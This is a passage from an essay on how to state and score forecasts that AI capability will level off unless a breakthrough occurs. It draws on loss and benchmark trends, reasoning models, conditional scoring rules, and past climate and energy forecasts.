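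Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a fall in loss of 0.028 came with a 10-point gain on the index. At the same ratio, a fall of 0.12 would bring more than 40 points, while the existing trend of 15 points a year brings about 11 in nine months. One pair of models is a poor basis for this ratio, which may not stay constant. Even so, the fall in loss seems to have produced a much smaller gain in measured capability than it might have. Either the gains from reasoning slowed at the same time, or the loss on OpenAI's code overstates how much its models improved in general.

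The capability trends also differ between companies. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment page opened in 2024, that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's. OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled that year, while Anthropic's held steady until late 2025 and then roughly doubled too. Nobody credited coding agents with the first doubling, because agents were not good enough in 2024, so nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit them with the second. Anthropic's doubling may have come later because it started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

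This is a strong objection to treating METR's result at Anthropic as proof that AI now speeds up AI research. But it doesn't explain the recent falls in loss, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and barely changes the loss.

### Were reasoning models a paradigm shift?

Reasoning models got around the limit Sutskever had described, so they count as a breakthrough in the sense used here. It is less clear whether they were also a paradigm shift.

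The case for a paradigm shift is that the main source of progress changed. Mowshowitz reads the loss data as showing that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning. Developers, who had mostly focused on training bigger models, began to focus on which problems to train them on and how long to run their reasoning.

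The case against calling reasoning models a breakthrough is that most of the ingredients were already in use. OpenAI had applied reinforcement learning to its chatbots since 2022, and researchers had been prompting models to write out intermediate steps since then too. Reasoning models are still pretrained Transformers. Epoch AI acknowledges that the boundary around them is blurred, because developers increased reinforcement learning, computation per answer and written reasoning over the same few months. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140, according to oaoage, although only 3.7 offered an extended reasoning mode.

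The return of pretraining in 2026 makes it hard to argue that reasoning models replaced it the way jets replaced propellers on fast aircraft. Engineers did not get large gains from better propellers after that switch, but pretraining and reinforcement learning are now both improving, and each makes the other more useful. Reasoning models look more like perpendicular recording, which left most of the disk drive in place.

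A forecaster who had excluded "a paradigm shift" would therefore have to argue about whether one had occurred. Excluding "large capability gains from reinforcement learning or from extra computing per answer" would avoid that argument, because both kinds of gain can in principle be observed without looking at the trend in capability.

### Scoring the claims

The loss claim held for OpenAI's released models for almost three years, but it was wrong about pretraining as a method. GPT-4.5 reduced the loss in early 2025, Anthropic's loss kept falling throughout, and OpenAI's fell steeply in 2026. Since Sutskever gave no date and said that pretraining "as we know it" would end, a defender can argue that pretraining in 2026 is different from the pretraining he meant. The defender would then have to explain what changed, and neither company has published an explanation.

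The forecast may have partly caused OpenAI's flat period. Raschka describes pretraining in those years as "boring" work, while most of the attention went to reinforcement learning for reasoning. The commenter gw describes two years of failed scaling, which suggests practical difficulties instead. The loss data isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The first date Villalobos and colleagues gave for running out of high-quality text was too early, as their revision conceded. The revised window runs to 2032, so that forecast could still prove right. They did not predict that the loss would stop falling by 2026. Their forecast assumed no new source of training data, and that assumption is already in doubt, because a reasoning model's own solutions can be used as training data once a computer has checked them. If text does run out and progress continues, much of the debate will be about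 whether such data counts as the exception they allowed for.

The capability claim was wrong as an unconditional forecast. The frontier score on Epoch's index has risen about twice as fast since 2024 as before. The speed-up appears mostly in mathematics and programming. Epoch's measure based on unusual machine-learning tasks did not speed up, but it kept rising at a constant rate rather than reaching a plateau.

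The capability claim is only a little better supported in its conditional form, which holds that capability would have levelled off if nobody had developed reasoning models. Models without reasoning still gained about 6 points a year, and GPT-4.5 improved clearly on GPT-4o. Developers can use reasoning models to produce training data for other models, so these gains may not show exactly what would have happened without the breakthrough. They suggest that progress would have been slower but would not have stopped.

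The new-method claim has the best short-term record of the three. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI got most of its gains from something other than better pretraining, largely as Sutskever had suggested. The claim that *only* a new method could help looks too strong after 2026. If gw is right, ordinary research and more computing power restarted OpenAI's pretraining. Even if AI systems did much of that research, that would be a new way of doing research, which is not what anyone meant by the claim in 2022 or 2024.

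### Marcus's reply

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), Marcus argued that the success of reasoning models supports the 2022 essay. "Neurosymbolic" refers to the hybrid systems he had called for. Reasoning models can write a program and run it with a code interpreter, which is a classic symbolic system. On this view, deep learning did reach its limits, and companies got past them by quietly adding the missing symbolic part.

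Evidence supports the reply. When xAI launched Grok 4 that month, it reported that the model scored about 25% without tools and about 39% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects. Progress did not speed up on Epoch's unusual machine-learning tasks, which give models no external tools. Many reasoning models also learn from exact, rule-based checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Marcus had pressed for combinations of this kind when many researchers thought scale alone would be enough.

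But tools cannot explain most of the gain. o1, which OpenAI released without a code interpreter, scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o. o3 scored another 6.5 points higher, and even if tools supplied all of that increase, about 70% of the total improvement came without them. Grok 4's tools also included web search, which helps more with facts than with symbolic reasoning. Epoch offers other reasons for the steady trend on its machine-learning tasks, including a limit of five attempts and having only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

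In step-by-step reasoning, the same neural network writes each step by predicting tokens, and nothing forces a step to follow from the previous one, as a rule in a program would. Marcus could still call this symbol manipulation, but if any useful sequence of written steps counts as symbolic, the excluded breakthrough becomes very broad. If the definition also includes AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program that combined neural networks with a conventional search through possible moves, then the hybrid breakthrough arrived in 2016, six years before Marcus wrote that deep learning needed it. A judge could not then say what still had to happen, so the forecast would fail the tests for a usable condition.

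Marcus was right to recommend hybrids, since tools do make models better, but that doesn't show that neural networks had hit a wall. Log-perplexity measures a network's predictions before any reinforcement learning, without an interpreter or written reasoning, and at OpenAI it improved faster in 2026 than in any period since GPT-4 came out.

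## How to state a forecast that depends on no AI breakthrough

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers, states that AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau by 2030 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Policymakers can't tell from this statement whether to plan for a 10% chance or a 50% chance, or how little progress would count as a plateau. Other recent AI forecasts have similar gaps.

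### "Plausible" by 2030

Bengio and colleagues call three outcomes "plausible" in a single sentence. Progress could slow or plateau, for example because data or energy runs short. It could continue at current rates, or it could accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research. Calling all three plausible rules out almost nothing, because one of them has to happen unless AI gets worse.

The report also draws on scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the scenario where progress stalls, the lack of a major algorithmic breakthrough is one of several causes. A list of causes can mean that all of them must occur together or that any one is enough. Suppose there is a 50% chance of no breakthrough and, independently, a 30% chance of a severe energy shortage. The chance of a stall is then 15% if it needs both and 65% if either is enough. The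 first reading makes more sense, because a missing breakthrough stops progress only when something else is already holding it back.

### AI100 on the limits of scaling

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford University, publishes an expert assessment every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the November 2026 edition attributes the main advances in generative AI to scaling, the use of ever more data and computing power. The edition also finds that scaling is now running into limits on both, and that the frontier is shifting towards reasoning and more computing per answer.

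This finding describes a limit and a way around it, but includes no date or measure. It also isn't a forecast that AI will level off. The panel also concludes that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. Readers could easily miss this if they saw only the headline of Constantin (2026), *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. The article reports that the panel expects the next phase to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

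Whether scaling is ending also depends on what "scaling" means. Bengio and colleagues call using more computing per answer "inference-time scaling", so in their terms the panel is describing a move from one kind of scaling to another. Within a month of the AI100 report, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published data showing that their pretraining loss fell quickly in 2026. A critic could say this refutes the panel's forecast, and a defender could reply that the gains seem to have come largely from better methods, as the panel expected. Unless the forecast specifies a measure of scaling, neither can show that the other is wrong.

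### A forecast with a stated condition

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) are much more exact in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The computing used for AI research and training also grew exponentially over those years, and they estimate how the time horizon will change if that growth slows.

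Let C be the computing used to train a model, E the computing used for experiments, and A the efficiency of the algorithms. The time horizon depends on A × C, which is called effective computing. If 1% more effective computing lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

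Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as E. If C and E both grow at a rate g,

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Since γ, λ and β are constants, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of the horizon. The horizon would then double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

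For future computing, the paper uses OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth stays near its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. The slowdown moves the date at which AI completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because that milestone is further off and more of the progress towards it happens in the slow period. For example, suppose the length of task AI can complete doubles every 7 months for the first five doublings and every 14 months after that. A milestone six doublings away then comes 7 months late, and one nine doublings away comes 28 months late.

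The forecast is conditional on there being no "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without more hardware. The model excludes this by treating computing power as the only input to algorithm research, so adding researchers, human or artificial, would not speed up that research. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable.

The forecast needs a stronger condition than the one in its abstract, because changes short of a singularity could also shorten the delay. An appendix to the paper adds research labour to the model. If labour and computing matter equally for research, and λ = β, the growth of the horizon is proportional to 1.5 × growth of computing + 0.5 × growth of labour. Suppose the two have been growing at the same rate, and growth in computing then halves. If labour keeps growing as before, the horizon grows at 63% of its old rate,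 not 50%. If AI systems double the growth of research labour, the horizon grows at 88% of its old rate. Neither case involves a singularity, but in both the delay would be shorter than the paper's.

The stronger condition may already be failing, since progress at Anthropic sped up in late 2025 without faster growth in training computing. The paper's own test compares large and small models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. A single value of γ explains about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, or 95% after correcting for how the models were trained. This is good evidence that γ is roughly constant, though the largest models fell a little below the line. The comparison does not test whether algorithms improve only as fast as computing grows.

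Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative and give no probability that OpenAI's spending will follow its forecasts or that the condition will hold. The 2033 date is therefore a projection.

### Where a paradigm shift begins

A forecaster could instead exclude "a paradigm shift in AI", but would have to define one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes the current paradigm as pretraining large Transformers, tuning them in several further stages, and letting them use extra computing when they answer. Improvements that many researchers are already pursuing on leading models, such as longer memory or the ability to keep learning after release, are "evolutions" of this paradigm. It defines a paradigm shift as something more drastic, such as a completely new architecture or way of training.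 The paper calls it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts and their effects.

Neither this nor Popper's argument about future knowledge prevents a forecaster from estimating how often new paradigms arrive. The chance of a plateau after a breakthrough is harder to estimate because it depends on what the breakthrough does. Forecasters still have some basis for an estimate, because some causes of a plateau would operate under any paradigm. Genewein and colleagues list one of them, a deliberate slowdown through regulation or after a public backlash.

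Their boundary puts reasoning models inside the current paradigm. By that definition, a forecast in early 2024 that capability would level off "without a paradigm shift" would have been wrong, because capability sped up without one.

Genewein and colleagues also expect paradigm shifts to come in response to the current approach hitting its ceiling. If so, a breakthrough becomes more likely once a plateau begins, and forecasting one year of flat progress is much safer than forecasting ten.

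The chance of a plateau without a breakthrough depends partly on where past gains in algorithmic efficiency came from. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of them to many small changes that add up, in which case progress without breakthroughs would be nearly as fast as before and a plateau should be unlikely. Gundlach and colleagues disagree, having traced most of the gains to two large changes. If they are right, excluding breakthroughs removes most algorithmic progress and makes a plateau much more likely.

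### The Transformer wager

Two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have bet on whether a paradigm shift will come. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still holds the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027, and Rush wins if not. As of early December 2026, Frankle looks very likely to win. In November 2025, the 19 forecasters on a similar Metaculus question (2024) gave a 98% chance that Transformers would still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027.

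A 98% forecast with a little over a year to run implies a hazard rate of about 0.02 a year, far below the 0.14 that came from counting past AI breakthroughs. The gap is reasonable because replacing the Transformer requires inventing a new architecture that beats it on most benchmarks, and other breakthroughs can leave it in place.

"Transformer-like" is the term most likely to cause a dispute. In a Transformer, a mechanism called attention lets each token draw directly on the tokens before it, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length. Genewein and colleagues mention newer designs, such as Mamba, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length. Developers can also mix the two. Suppose the best model on 1 January had one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Frankle could call it Transformer-like because it still uses attention, and Rush could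 object that most of its layers are Mamba layers.

A stricter version could require attention in at least half of the layers that pass information between tokens. This would remove one source of argument, but judges would need to know the design of the leading models, which companies rarely publish.

The wager also shows that a clear condition can be wrong for a plateau forecast. Its condition covers only the architecture. Transformers kept their lead through 2024 and 2025 while progress in capability sped up, so someone who correctly gave Frankle a 98% chance of winning would have learned almost nothing about whether progress would level off.

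### A template, with one claim rewritten

In the template below, a forecaster fills in each part of the claim separately. The last column shows an example based on the sentence from Bengio and colleagues about a plateau by 2030, using only the energy limit. They give no threshold or probabilities, so those in the table are invented to illustrate the method.

| Part | What to state | Rewritten claim |
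|---|---|---|
| Quantity and measure | What levels off, who measures it, and how little growth counts | The best score of any released model on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by less than 5 points in total during 2029 and 2030 (illustrative threshold) |
| Limit and its assumption | Why growth would stop, and what has to stay true | Too little electricity is available for training computing to keep growing quickly, and better algorithms do not make up for it |
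| Excluded breakthrough | The event that would break the assumption | In some calendar year from 2027, better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a fixed score more than tenfold (illustrative threshold) |
| Date | When judges check | 31 December 2030 |
| Chance of no breakthrough | A probability | 0.5 (illustrative) |
| Chance of a plateau without one | A probability | 0.2 (illustrative) |
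| Chance of a plateau despite one | A probability | 0.05 (illustrative) |
| Unconditional forecast | The two branches combined | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 (illustrative) |

The rewritten claim is that the best score has a one-in-eight chance of barely changing in 2029 and 2030, and a one-in-five chance if no breakthrough of the stated kind arrives.

The threshold of 5 points separates a plateau from a slowdown, which the original sentence does not distinguish. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, the best score would rise by 30 points in two years, so a plateau means less than a sixth of that pace. If the index responds to computing as the time horizon does in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a plateau would require growth in computing to drop from about fourfold a year to about 26% a year. That would take a severe shortage, so the illustrative chance of a plateau is only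 0.2 even without a breakthrough. A forecaster who also cares about slowdowns can add a second forecast with a higher threshold, such as 20 points.

The forecast's assumption about algorithms determines which breakthrough it excludes. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms normally cut the computing needed by a factor of about 3.5 a year, so a tenfold cut would stand out. Researchers can measure such a cut on older benchmarks and smaller models, without checking whether the best score is still rising. The main weakness is that tests on small models may miss a method that helps only at large scale, and a company may keep such a method secret. The forecaster should therefore say who will judge whether a breakthrough has occurred, and whether a company's own statement is enough evidence.

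At the past rate of 0.14 breakthroughs a year, the chance of none in four years is 0.57, and at double that rate it is about a third. The illustrative 0.5 is between the two, and closer to the first because a tenfold cut in one year is a demanding standard. Forecasters often leave this row blank. The chip industry's roadmap, for example, used red marks to show where progress needed a breakthrough, but the marks didn't show how likely one was.

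Bengio and colleagues also mention a shortage of data, and a forecast based on that shortage would have to exclude a different breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues match each bottleneck with developments that might relieve it. For data, these include simulations, text that models generate themselves, and methods that learn more from each example. A forecaster can turn such a list into a condition by identifying what the developments have in common. Each of these would break the assumption that better models need more human-written text.

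### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics may object that a figure like 0.125 looks like a measurement when it is only three guesses combined. On this view, writing "plausible" is more honest because it doesn't imply knowledge that nobody has.

A vague phrase can hide disagreement even among the people who chose it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

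A forecaster who is unsure can give ranges. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of no breakthrough is between 0.3 and 0.75, the chance of a plateau without one is between 0.1 and 0.4, and the chance of a plateau despite one is between 0.02 and 0.1. The lowest values give an overall chance of a plateau of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 4%. The highest give 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1, or about 33%. The range is wide, but even its top end makes a plateau less likely than not, which readers could not learn from a forecast that only called a plateau "plausible".

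Of the three guesses, the chance of a plateau without a breakthrough affects the result most. With the other two at their central values, raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the result from 7.5% to 22.5%. Moving the chance of no breakthrough across its whole range raises the result only from 9.5% to about 16%. For this claim, studying electricity supply would therefore help more than arguing about how often breakthroughs come.

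Critics are right that 12.5% is too precise, since nobody can justify choosing it over 11% or 14%. A forecaster should publish "about one in eight", along with the range. The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary, since a rise of 4.9 points would count as a plateau and a rise of 5.1 would not. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving probabilities for several thresholds.

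## How to score a forecast whose condition may fail

In 1928 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti described someone who bets that a coin will land heads if they throw it, and then never throws it. In formal logic the statement is true, because its "if" part is false, but the bettor cannot claim to have won. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, traces de Finetti's answer through his early manuscripts. The bettor wins if the coin lands heads, loses if it's tails, and gets the stake back if nobody throws it. De Finetti's 1932 lectures give the example of a bet on a football match that is void if the match is a draw.

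A forecast with a no-breakthrough condition can work the same way. If a breakthrough comes, the forecast is called off, meaning nobody scores it, because its condition did not hold.

### Called-off bets and conditional pairs

Called-off bets also show why a forecaster's probabilities have to fit together. The forecaster in the worked example gives 0.6 to no breakthrough and 0.8 to a plateau without one, so the chance of both should be 0.48. Suppose the forecaster says 0.40 instead, and will buy or sell bets at these prices. An opponent can then make three trades:

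- Buy, for 40p, a ticket that pays £1 if no breakthrough comes and growth stops.
- Sell, for 80p, a ticket that pays £1 if growth stops, with a refund if a breakthrough comes.
- Buy, for 32p, a ticket that pays 80p if a breakthrough comes.

The opponent takes in 80p and spends 72p. One of the other two tickets pays exactly what the opponent later owes on the 80p ticket, so the forecaster loses 8p in every case. In *La prévision* (1937), de Finetti derived the rule P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B) from the requirement that prices must not guarantee a loss.

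Metaculus uses called-off forecasts in its conditional pairs. The condition is the "parent" question and the outcome is the "child". Metaculus scores only the branch that happened. If Bing misses a 5% market share, for example, Metaculus does not score the forecasts conditional on Bing reaching it. Metaculus later allowed the child to be a quantity, so a forecaster can also predict the level at which growth will stop.

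A pair of forecasts, one for each outcome of the condition, improves on a single forecast that is called off if its condition fails, because one of the two always gets a score. But that score is weak evidence about the difference between them. In 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of five American indicators, each depending on whether Donald Trump won that year's election. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* reports that by the end of 2022 only two of the five had beaten chance. Forecasters expected the United States to rank about 20th in the World Happiness Report if Trump won and 18th if he lost. He lost, and it ranked 15th. The forecast missed by more than the gap between the two predictions, so it is hard to learn anything from the gap.

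### The forecaster who never gets a score

A forecaster who always attaches a condition that fails will never get a score. In a field where breakthroughs are common, a forecaster can predict a plateau "without a breakthrough" for decades and never build up a bad record.

Forecasters can already make their records look better by choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show this for the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Someone who averages 0.09 can protect that average by skipping every question whose true chance lies between 10% and 90%. Even if they know that chance exactly, an honest answer has an expected score worse than 0.09. Attaching a condition that is likely to fail has a similar effect, because the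 forecaster appears to answer the question but will probably not be scored on it.

The remedy is to score the condition as well. A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, is such a rule. If the forecaster believes the chance is p and reports q, the expected score is

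p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

The slope of the expected log score with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. A perfect score is zero, and all other scores are negative.

Taking logarithms of de Finetti's rule turns the product into a sum:

ln P(A and B) = ln P(B) + ln P(A | B)

If B is "no breakthrough" and A is "growth stops", the forecaster gets one score for forecasting B and another for forecasting A given B. The two add up to the score for the whole forecast.

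Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each forecast a 0.8 chance of a plateau if no breakthrough comes. Ben also gives a 0.9 chance that no breakthrough comes, and Carl gives that a 0.6 chance. Ana gives no probability for it.

| Forecaster | Chance of no breakthrough | Score if a breakthrough comes | Score if none comes and growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Not given | None | ln 0.8 = −0.22 |
| Ben | 0.9 | ln 0.1 = −2.30 | ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.33 |
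| Carl | 0.6 | ln 0.4 = −0.92 | ln 0.6 + ln 0.8 = −0.73 |

If a breakthrough comes, Carl outscores Ben by ln 4, or 1.39, because he gave the breakthrough four times the probability that Ben did. Ben's lower score isn't evidence against his view of the limit, which was the same as Carl's. If Carl also gave a 0.1 probability to a plateau even after a breakthrough, and growth continues, ln 0.9 is added to his score, for a total of −1.02.

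If the organisers add up the scores and count a missing score as zero, Ana comes first in both columns. They should either require a probability for the condition or compare her with the others only on the conditional claim. Hubbert would be in Ana's position on shale oil, because he gave no probability that anyone would learn to produce it.

The Brier scores for the two parts of a forecast do not generally add up to the score for the whole. If no breakthrough comes and growth stops, Carl scores 0.16 on the condition and 0.04 on the conditional claim, for a total of 0.20. He scores 0.27 on the single event "no breakthrough and a plateau", to which he gave a probability of 0.48. Scoring the two parts separately would still reward honesty, but the total would depend on how the organisers divided the forecast.

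Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proves a related result for prediction markets that use scoring rules to set prices. The logarithmic rule is the only one under which a bet on A given B leaves the market's probability of B unchanged. Under this rule, a physicist could bet on what glass fibres can do without moving the market's estimate of when someone will invent a replacement.

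Under the logarithmic score, a forecast that gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity. This happened to the combined forecast of American Covid deaths in the Open Philanthropy project. Organisers can prevent it by limiting forecasts to between 1% and 99%, though this slightly distorts the forecasts of people who are rightly more certain than that.

No scoring rule can make up for a short record. Suppose events happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster gains about 0.02 per question on average, so it takes about 240 independent questions to give them a 95% chance of having the better total score. If 40% of conditions fail, testing the conditional claims alone takes about 400 questions, because only those whose condition holds can be scored. Condition scores accumulate faster because every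 forecast produces one.

### Running the old forecast with the real inputs

If a forecast comes from a model, a judge can ask what the model would have predicted with the right inputs. This works well for climate models. They calculate warming from assumed emissions, which depend on politics and economics as well as physics.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, scored 17 projections published since 1970 by comparing projected and observed warming per unit of forcing, without rerunning the old models. Forcing is the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, measured in watts per square metre. Suppose a model projected 0.6°C of warming from 1.2 units of forcing, and the world warmed by 0.4°C under 0.8 units. The projection was 50% too warm, but the ratio is 0.5 in both cases, so the model's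 physics passes this test. The method assumes that warming is roughly proportional to forcing.

On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with what happened, and after the adjustment 14 were. The best-known example is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which overestimated later warming by about 54%. It also overestimated the growth in forcing by 27%. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

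The adjustment can also show that a forecast was right by luck. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere responds to forcing at once, when the oceans delay the warming. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors partly cancelled. One 1970 projection that had matched the temperature record failed once Hausfather and colleagues corrected for forcing.

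The method doesn't work when the assumed inputs are very different from the real ones. In Hansen's low scenario, forcing stays roughly constant after 2000, but the simulated world keeps warming because the oceans are still responding to earlier forcing. This makes warming per unit of forcing look too high. The same model therefore passes the test under one scenario and fails it under another.

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares each year's Reference case projections with what happened and averages the percentage errors, without correcting the inputs. Projections of total energy consumption were off by 9.2% on average. Those of crude oil production were off by 19.4%, and about two-thirds of them were too low. Oil price projections, which EIA makes outside the model and then feeds in, were off by about 45%. These averages don't show how much of the error in the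 oil production projections came from the price and how much from the model.

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) comes closer to a correction because it also looks at the alternative cases that EIA published alongside the main one. One of them assumed more oil and gas in the ground and faster technical progress. Even projections of this kind underestimated how quickly oil production would grow. They allowed for better drilling, but less improvement than the industry achieved. Both reviews list technological breakthroughs among the causes of error.

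A breakthrough is harder to enter into a model than an emissions figure. Emissions are already an input to a climate model, and scientists can measure them without looking at the temperature. Forecasters usually leave the breakthrough out of a plateau model, so there is no input to update. Hubbert's model has one input that could represent shale drilling, the ultimately recoverable resource. But nobody knows the final total, and estimates of it rely partly on the production that the forecast is supposed to predict. A larger total would also make the predicted date of the peak less accurate, because the model cannot represent oil that became available only after 2008. In the later logistic version, a total of 350 billion barrels puts the American peak in 1982, twelve years too late.

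Some inputs to an AI forecast are easier to correct fairly than others. A judge could rerun Whitfill and colleagues' model of AI time horizons with the computing power that companies later bought. The judge would have to count reasoning models as an improvement in algorithms. If the judge estimates that improvement from the rise in capability, the corrected forecast will fit whatever happened, so the correction is fair only if somebody has measured the improvement separately, for example on older benchmarks.

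Forecasts based on judgement have no model to rerun. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The method is meant for questions that will never have an answer, which could include what would have happened without the breakthrough. On questions that did have answers, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored with a proper scoring rule. The method's weakness is that forecasters who share a mistake still score well, as the engineers who expected chip voltages to keep falling would have.

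### When the forecast changes the outcome

All of this assumes that publishing a forecast does not affect what happens. A warning can prevent what it predicts, as the history of synthetic nitrogen suggests, and then an accurate forecast may not exist. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half then leads to few infections, and any other forecast leads to many, so every forecast is wrong.

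A conditional forecast such as "many infections without distancing, few with it" fixes this problem, because it is correct whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues show that conditioning guarantees a correct forecast if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition and nothing else influences both the condition and the outcome.

A plateau forecast may meet neither requirement. A warning that attracts researchers affects growth by changing the chance of a breakthrough, which is not a problem. But if the warning also frightens investors away from ordinary improvements, it makes a plateau more likely even without a breakthrough, so the conditional probability depends on the warning. Research budgets cause a subtler problem because they affect both breakthroughs and ordinary progress. If no breakthrough comes despite a loud warning, budgets were probably small, which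 is another reason to expect a plateau. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may be hard to justify in practice.

Even where a correct conditional forecast exists, an ordinary proper score may reward a false one. Boeken and colleagues' numbers fit a funder who can pay for one of two research programmes and picks the one with the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster sends the money to the better programme and expects a Brier score of 0.25. A dishonest one reports 20% for the better programme and the true 25% for the other. The funder picks the worse programme, and the forecaster expects a Brier score of

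0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.19

which is better than 0.25. The lie costs nothing, because it concerns the branch that never happens. The forecaster has steered the funder towards the outcome that is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this kind of manipulation in general, and in some cases the forecaster gains by misreporting even the branch that does happen.

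They offer two solutions. One is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. If a success is worth 1, the lie lowers the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.25, and an accuracy bonus capped at, say, 0.2 is too small to make up the difference. The funder needs to know roughly how much the options differ in expected payoff, and has to act on the forecast. This suits grants and policies but not the no-breakthrough condition itself, because nobody can simply choose whether a breakthrough comes.

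The other solution removes the reward for picking easy questions. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term is the forecaster's error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and the dishonest forecaster reduced this term from 0.25 to 0.19. Boeken and colleagues estimate the second term from the outcomes and subtract it. For yes-or-no outcomes, the estimate needs at least two results from each branch that occurs. This could work for a batch of similar forecasts, such as sales of many products, but a forecast that AI progress will level off by 2030 produces only one result.

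Neither solution is much help for a single plateau forecast. Ordinary scores are still reasonable for most forecasters, since few can influence research budgets, but they are less safe for a government agency or an industry roadmap that investors follow. Organisers could keep such a forecast sealed until the outcome is known, but then nobody could use it as a warning.

### Rules for doubtful conditions

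A condition can pass the four tests for usability and still leave doubtful cases. In the Transformer wager, a language model that mixes attention with newer designs would be one such case. Agreeing on three rules in advance makes these cases easier to settle.

The forecaster should name a judge who has no stake in the result, which excludes the forecaster, the critics, and any company that may want to call its own product a breakthrough. The judge should decide whether a breakthrough occurred before seeing whether growth stopped, or at least without using the growth figures as evidence.

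Partial credit is fairer than forcing a yes or no. Suppose the judge gives a weight of 0.7 to "a breakthrough came" and 0.3 to "none came", and growth continued. Carl would have scored −1.02 if the breakthrough had been clear, and ln 0.6 + ln 0.2 = −2.12 if there had clearly been none. His score is

0.7 × (−1.02) + 0.3 × (−2.12) = −1.35

If a judge decides whether an unclear condition was met, forecasters have to predict that decision as well as what will happen. But cancelling every doubtful forecast would be worse, because it would reward people for choosing vague conditions.

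Organisers should also fix a scoring date and score all the forecasts then, including those whose condition has already failed. A breakthrough is visible as soon as it happens, but "no breakthrough in five years" takes five years to confirm. At a rate of 0.14 breakthroughs a year, about 13% of five-year forecasts would fail their condition in the first year. If organisers scored those immediately, every early result would be a breakthrough, and someone who always predicts one would rank first. The condition also needs an earlier deadline than the outcome, such as 30 June for growth measured on 31 December. Otherwise a breakthrough in the last week would cancel the forecast before it could affect growth.

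## How to act on a forecast that depends on no breakthrough

A government deciding whether to prepare for more capable AI needs an unconditional forecast of whether progress will continue. It also needs to know what it would lose by preparing too much or too little.

### When a hedge pays

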